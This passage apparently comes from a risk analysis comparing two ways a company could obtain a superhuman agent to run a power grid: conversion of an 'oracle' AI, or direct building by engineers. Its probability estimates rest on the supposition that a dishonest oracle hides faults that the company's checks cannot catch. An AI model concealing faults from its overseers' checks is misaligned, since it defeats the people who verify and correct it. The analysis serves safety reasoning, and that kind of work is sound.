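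An agent that people build directly can't inherit an oracle's aims or traits, so only two of the four conditions apply. If the engineers have a chance t of teaching it the intended goal, the earlier figures give a 0.95t chance of a good agent. The figure for conversion is 0.73 before any checks, so conversion is better if t is below about 0.77. After the events of 2026, 0.77 seems optimistic for a superhuman agent.

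Checking favors direct building, because engineers' honest mistakes are easier to find than faults a dishonest oracle has hidden. Suppose again that the company's check catches nine in ten accidental faults and none from a dishonest oracle. Direct building is then better if the engineers' chance of success is above about 40%. The oracle's skill is a large advantage, but the company loses much of it if a dishonest oracle can reliably get past the check.

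Engineers without an oracle might be unable to build such an agent. The company would then choose between the oracle's agent and its present operators, who could keep running the grid with the oracle's advice.
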